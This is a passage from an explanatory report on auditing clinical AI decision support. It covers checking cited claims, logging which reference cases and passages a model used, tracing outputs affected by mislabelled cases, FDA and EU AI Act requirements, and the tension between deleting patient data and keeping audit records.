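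Ashoo's account doesn't mention whether the false statements in either experiment came with sources, so the results don't show how well clinicians check citations. But clinicians missed many errors when they read AI text, so relying on doctors to become suspicious and then open the source is a weak safeguard. A fair test would give two groups the same false statements, include source links for only one group, and record which links people opened.

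Even a clinician who opens every link can miss an error in how the answer combines the sources. Ashoo points out that each citation can be legitimate and each sentence defensible while the final recommendation is wrong. Patients may find such errors even harder to catch. *Position* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) argues that retrieval systems can be dangerous for patients even when the content is literally accurate.

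### Checking one cited claim

A doctor who can't check 33 references can still check the one cited for the sentence that would change the patient's treatment. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model gives this answer with a link to a trial: "Drug A lowers the risk of stroke by 30% in people with atrial fibrillation and severe kidney disease."

1. **Write out the whole claim.** A link may be attached to just a word or two. In Wallat and colleagues' experiment, the cited text was typically about four tokens (words or parts of words) long. Here the claim has four parts: the drug, the patients, the outcome and the 30%.
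2. **Open the source.** The trial exists, and the journal hasn't retracted it.
3. **Find the passage and check the number.** The risk of stroke fell from 2.0% to 1.4% a year. That is a 30% reduction, as the answer states, but it means only six fewer strokes a year for every 1,000 people treated.
4. **Check the drug and the patients.** The trial did test drug A, but it excluded people with severe kidney disease. The source therefore doesn't support the claim for this patient.
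5. **Look for what the answer left out.** The doctor now needs evidence about people with severe kidney disease, and should also look for newer trials. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* advises clinicians to be wary if a tool cites papers from 2011 and nothing from the last two years, or gives a confident answer on a topic they know is disputed.

The abstract might well have been enough for the first three checks, but the exclusion would usually be in the methods section. A doctor short of time should therefore check who took part in the trial before rechecking the arithmetic.

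These steps don't show whether the model used the trial. A hospital or developer can test this if it saved the retrieved passages and can edit them. In a copy of the passage, it would change "1.4%" to "1.8%", which lowers the reduction from 30% to 10%, and update any mention of the 30% to match. It would then ask the question again with the edited copy. If the answer changes to 10%, the passage influenced it.

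If the answer stays at 30%, the figure may have come from another retrieved passage, so the tester should edit every passage that contains it and try again. As with stored cases, the tester should also run the test several times with both the original and edited passages. If the model still answers 30% when no passage contains that figure, the figure probably comes from its training data, and the hospital can't count on a new guideline to change the model's answers to doctors.

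## Keeping a record that an auditor can use

A hospital can test whether a language model used a guideline only if it saved the passages the model received. It also needs a record of the stored patient cases that a system retrieved. An auditor may need the five photographs on the dermatology screen 18 months after a doctor looked at them, because a patient has complained or a pathologist has corrected a diagnosis. By then the hospital may have replaced the model, added thousands of cases and relabelled some of the old ones.

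Showing cases and keeping a record are separate functions, and software can have either one without the other. A classifier that displays only a score can still be auditable if it logs enough. If a system displays five cases and saves nothing, the auditor has to rely on the doctor's memory of them.

### What the log has to hold

| What to save | What an auditor can't establish without it |
| --- | --- |
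| The patient's image, as the model received it | Whether the model got the right image or a damaged copy, and what a rerun would give |
| Versions of the classifier and the embedding network | Which model to rerun, since a new embedding can replace almost every neighbour |
| Version of the reference set | Whether the set held a closer case that the search missed |
| Identifiers and distances of every case used | Which cases affected the output, and how much each one counted |
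| The labels of those cases at the time | Why the vote came out as it did, if someone has changed a label since |
| Settings, such as the number of neighbours, the cutoff and any filter | Why these neighbours led to "melanoma", and whether their labels could have disagreed |
| The output | Whether a rerun gives the same answer |
| The contents of the screen | What the doctor knew when making the decision |
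| The doctor's diagnosis and actions | Whether the output affected the patient's care |

The log should list every case the program used, even if the screen showed only some of them. If a program counts the labels of 20 neighbours and displays five, a log of the display misses 15 votes. The log should also include any changes the doctor made. MetaOptima's tool, for example, lets users remove poor matches, and without a record of those removals an auditor might find a vote of 1.00 and be unable to explain it.

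The record must include the data that the model received, because a link to the patient's file isn't always enough. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* describes Decision2Care, an agent for emergency and intensive care that reads a patient's own records step by step. In 8 of the 72 cases in one experiment, a formatting error stripped the numbers from 11 laboratory results before the agent received them. The original records still had the numbers, so an auditor who checked those records would have seen values that the agent never received.

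Saving the software's output is more reliable than rerunning it later, because a rerun can produce a different decision. When researchers asked Decision2Care the same treatment questions again about unchanged records, the probability of a positive decision changed by only 0.012 on average, but 73 of 3,875 positive decisions (about 2%) crossed the 0.50 threshold.

The results of a case search can vary too. Spada and colleagues note that retrieval systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search to avoid comparing an image with every stored case. This kind of search can miss a close case, and rebuilding its index may change which cases it misses.

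A hospital may also lose access to the model. Decision2Care mainly ran on version 1.13.0 of Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that the researchers used through an online account. A hospital can log the version number, but it can rerun that version only while the company keeps it available. Version 1.14.0 had nearly the same average accuracy (85.6%, against 86.5% for version 1.13.0), but we can't tell from these averages how many patients would get a different diagnosis.

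Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. An embedding of 2,048 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes, so 1,000 patients a day would add about 3 gigabytes a year, plus the images, which the hospital normally keeps anyway. Instead of copying the reference set every night, the hospital can date each change, for example by recording that a case had the label "melanoma" from 3 March 2025 and "nevus" from 14 November 2026. The auditor can then rebuild the set as it was on any day.

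### Finding the outputs that used a mislabelled case

Suppose the case with those dates is case B from the earlier neighbour vote, in which cases A to E gave a patient a weighted melanoma score of 0.71. A pathologist has looked at B's tissue again and found an ordinary mole. The hospital searches its log for B's identifier and finds three outputs:

| Output | Weight of case B | Weight of all melanomas | Weight of all five cases | Original score | Corrected score |
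| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.33 | 10.33 | 14.50 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 13.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

The auditor gets each corrected score by subtracting B's weight from the melanomas' weight and dividing by the same total. Only output 1 changes from melanoma to nevus if the cutoff is one half, and only output 3 does if it is one quarter. An auditor who didn't know the cutoff couldn't tell which patient had received the wrong prediction.

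In this example, the hospital would check whether the affected patient had an unnecessary biopsy. The opposite error is more urgent, because if B were a melanoma stored as a nevus, some patients might have an untreated cancer. The hospital should first contact those whose corrected scores rise above the cutoff.

Searching for a mislabelled case's identifier can miss some affected outputs, even when the program uses a neighbour vote. One program described earlier used the share of melanomas in its whole collection, 35/107 or 0.327, as the cutoff for the weighted vote. Correcting one case's label from melanoma to nevus lowers that cutoff to 34/107, or 0.318. The output for a patient with a score of 0.32 would then change from nevus to melanoma, even if the corrected case was never among that patient's neighbours.

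With a post-hoc lookup, correcting B's label changes only what the screen shows. If the classifier was also trained on B, the wrong label may have affected its score, but the log of retrieved cases can't show by how much. To measure the effect, the hospital would need to know which versions of the model had trained on B, then retrain each version several times with the corrected label to average out chance differences.

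The wrong label on the screen may still have misled a doctor, so the auditor should find every patient whose doctor saw B and compare the doctor's diagnosis before and after seeing it, if the log has both.

A label-matched lookup makes some errors harder to trace. If B is stored as a melanoma but is really a nevus, it should not have appeared beside predictions of melanoma, and the auditor can find every screen where it did by searching the log for its identifier. But a melanoma stored as a nevus would have been missing from screens where it belonged. The log entries for those patients don't contain its identifier, so the auditor has to repeat the searches with the corrected label.

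A system like EviScreen, which feeds retrieved patches into another network, needs the most work after a label is corrected. Changing a case's label from diseased to healthy moves its patches into the healthy bank, where they may become close matches for patients for whom the system had not retrieved them before. The safest check is to rerun every case from the affected period with the old network and the corrected banks.

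### What clinicians found in an agent's log

The Decision2Care study is useful because clinicians reviewed the system's log, although the system doesn't retrieve other patients' cases. For each step, the log contains the question the model was asked, the information available about the patient, the probability of every option, and the rule used to turn those probabilities into an action.

This was enough to investigate the agent's most confident mistakes. In 4 of 546 emergency admissions, it gave a wrong diagnosis with a confidence of at least 0.70. Each time, its logged confidence had jumped after a single imaging report. When the researchers removed that report and repeated the diagnosis, the agent got three of the four cases right.

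The fourth patient had pancreatitis, but the ultrasound report suggested an inflamed gallbladder and the agent had not ordered pancreatic enzyme tests. Adding the enzyme result did not change the agent's diagnosis, but it lowered the confidence to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician.

In the review, three intensive-care clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each assessed the same 72 patients. They first predicted each patient's survival from all the available records, a median of 124 per patient. They then saw which records the agent had retrieved (a median of 54%), the probabilities behind each step, and its prediction. They didn't know whether the patient had survived.

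| Clinicians' judgment | Number of the 216 reviews |
| --- | --- |
| The agent left an essential record unread | 20 (9%) |
| The agent took an unnecessary step | 122 (56%) |
| The predicted survival interval was right | 143 (66%) |
| The prediction was at least defensible | 182 (84%) |

Of the 20 reviews that found that the agent hadn't read an essential record, 15 involved patients with acute kidney injury or sepsis. For pulmonary embolism, all 21 reviews found an unnecessary step. The clinicians had different standards, though. One found unnecessary steps in 38% of the cases and another in 76%, so a hospital shouldn't rely on one reviewer to decide whether an agent searches efficiently.

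The clinicians could notice unread records because they had the whole file. A reader who has only the evidence an agent chose can't notice them, as with the untested abdominal fluid in CliniCARE-Bench.

Even with the log, the clinicians did not reject most of the wrong predictions. The researchers had deliberately included many errors, and 33 of the 72 predictions about survival to 90 days were wrong. These 33 received 99 of the 216 reviews. Clinicians rated the prediction as less than defensible in only 34 of the 216, so even if all 34 were of wrong predictions, they rated a wrong prediction as at least defensible in the other 65. By the same reasoning, they agreed with the predicted survival interval in at least 26 of the 99.

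This is less damning than it sounds. The middle rating meant "defensible, I would differ", so some of the 65 reviews expressed disagreement. Death is also hard to predict, so a sensible estimate can turn out wrong. For 20 of the 33 wrong predictions, at least two of the three clinicians had made the same kind of error on their own.

The study can't show whether the log helped, because nobody judged the predictions without it. A direct test would give all the reviewers the predictions but only half of them the log, then compare how often each group rejected wrong predictions and accepted right ones.

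### What US law requires

US law uses the phrase "independently review the basis" to decide which software counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, decision-support software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain signals, such as those from a heart monitor.
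2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

The FDA gives its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January. It isn't binding, but it indicates which software the agency intends to regulate.

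The dermatology screen fails the first condition because it analyses a photograph of the patient's skin. One of the guidance's examples of a device is software that ranks possible diagnoses by how an abnormality looks in an image. Adding similar cases therefore can't exempt an image classifier, however well they explain its output. A search tool that gives no diagnosis would probably fail too if its maker intends it for diagnosis, since it has to process the image to find matches. Software that fails a condition is still legal, but the agency regulates it as a device, as it does QuantX.

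Similar cases could help software that uses only written records meet the fourth condition. One acceptable example in the guidance is software that suggests follow-up for people with a chronic lung disease, based on their age and how much they walk. It compares how much the patient walks on average with the average for people in its database of similar age, disease severity and background.

The FDA also recommends telling the professional what information the software used, how its developers built and tested it, whether the data represent the professional's own patients, and whether any expected information is missing. In another example, the developer of software for planning follow-up after mammograms discloses that it trained the software on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The software still fails the fourth condition because the professional can't see which inputs it used, how the cases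 were distributed or which variables influenced the recommendation, and showing five similar cases wouldn't provide any of that information.

If the cases retrieved by a post-hoc lookup had no part in a recommendation, they are not its basis in the ordinary sense. The guidance suggests usability tests in some situations, but it doesn't ask developers to test whether the material they display affected the output. A developer could therefore present cases that professionals find easy to understand but that had no effect on the recommendation.

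At the FDA's March 2026 town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, agency staff explained that urgency now counts only under the fourth condition. Software for urgent decisions fails that condition because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Decision2Care reads radiologists' reports instead of images and keeps a detailed log, but it would probably still fail the fourth condition if a hospital used it in emergencies.

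None of the four conditions requires a log of past outputs. They concern what a professional can review when making a decision, so software could meet all of them without keeping any record an auditor could use. Other rules may require records from software that counts as a device, but the guidance doesn't cover those rules.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs, but its duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply to medical devices. According to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, an AI medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before it goes on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 August 2028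 as the new date when the duties start to apply to AI in products such as medical devices. The date for the separate list of high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027.

As adopted in 2024, the Act sets three duties that bear on reference cases:

- **Logging:** a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Organisations that use it must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
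- **Transparency:** users must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
- **Human oversight:** the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or override its output.

Showing a doctor similar cases doesn't meet the logging duty, because it doesn't create a record. It could contribute to transparency if the doctor also knows how the software chose the cases, including whether it filtered them by predicted diagnosis. Contrasting cases might support oversight by helping a doctor notice an error, though experiments so far show little sign of this.

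The logging duty is also less specific than an auditor would want. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, the Act requires the log to record which reference database the system searched and the input that led to a match. It doesn't specify such entries for medical devices, even though a clinical case search works in much the same way.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. If a mislabelled case was in steady use for 18 months before anyone noticed, a hospital that kept logs for only six months could trace about a third of the outputs that used it.

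Medical devices may never have to meet these duties. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), AI medical devices would stay within the scope of the Act but would no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains. The Commission could still add specific rules later. A hospital that wants to trace mislabelled cases should therefore write its logging requirements into the purchase contract instead of waiting for the law.

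### When a patient's case has to be deleted

Spada and colleagues list privacy constraints among the reasons hospitals have been slow to adopt image retrieval. Every reference case is another patient's medical data, and removing the name may not make it anonymous. A skin photograph can include a tattoo, a head scan contains the outline of the face, and a rare disease combined with a date and a hospital may identify one person. The audit log adds to the risk because it links each new patient to several earlier ones.

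The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. There are exceptions, for instance where the law requires an organisation to keep the data or someone needs them for a legal claim. Whether an exception covers a particular reference case or log entry depends on why the hospital holds it. Patients may also withdraw consent, or a data-sharing agreement may end.

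Suppose the hospital has to delete case A, the closest melanoma in the earlier example. If the log contains only identifiers, the auditor can look up the other four cases and recompute a score of 0.56, but can't explain the recorded 0.71. If the log also contains A's label and distance, the auditor can still reproduce the 0.71, but nobody can check whether A looked like the patient's lesion or was labeled correctly.

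Deleting a few cases can affect many records. If a system draws on 1,000 stored cases and uses five for each output, deleting 1% of the cases would leave gaps in the records of about 5% of past outputs, assuming it used all cases equally often.

Hospitals have several ways to limit the damage, each with a cost:

| Approach | What the auditor can still do | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the image and embedding, but keep the label and distance in the log | Recompute a neighbour vote | The auditor can't check the image or the label, and the remaining entry may still count as personal data |
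| Keep a digital fingerprint of the image, a short code computed from the file | Confirm that a copy found elsewhere is the one the system used | The fingerprint is useless if no copy survives |
| Replace patient identifiers with codes and store the key separately | Trace a case to the patient's file with permission | Someone has to protect the key, and the image itself may still identify the patient |
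| Keep a sealed copy for a fixed period | Reconstruct the whole output until the period ends | The hospital holds sensitive data for longer, and may have no right to after a valid deletion request |
| Use only cases from patients who agreed to long-term storage | Reconstruct most outputs | The reference set is smaller, and patients can still change their minds |

The last approach could be especially costly for rare diseases, which may already have too few stored cases to win a vote.

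Aletheia avoids part of the problem by never collecting patient identifiers, but this would make it hard to find a patient's stored case if they asked for it to be deleted.

Deletion also conflicts with protecting the log. An auditor needs to know that nobody altered an entry after a patient came to harm, so a log should allow additions but no changes. A hospital can do both by storing images and personal details separately and putting only codes, labels, distances and fingerprints in the permanent log. It can then delete an image without rewriting the log, although it may have to delete the remaining log entries too if they still identify someone.

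If the classifier was trained on the deleted case, the case still affects the model. Retraining without the case would remove its effect from future outputs, but the auditor still needs the old model to reconstruct past ones. Keeping the old model only for audits is a reasonable compromise if the law allows it.

Running the model inside the hospital would keep patient data on site and let the hospital preserve the exact version. Decision2Care tested two models that can run on a single small computer. Their overall accuracy was 85.9% and 87.2%, compared with 86.5% for Jev. For urinary tract infections, their accuracy was only 61.1% and 52.2%, compared with 82.2% for Jev. These figures are uncertain because there were only 18 such patients, but a hospital should still check accuracy for each disease before it switches models for privacy.
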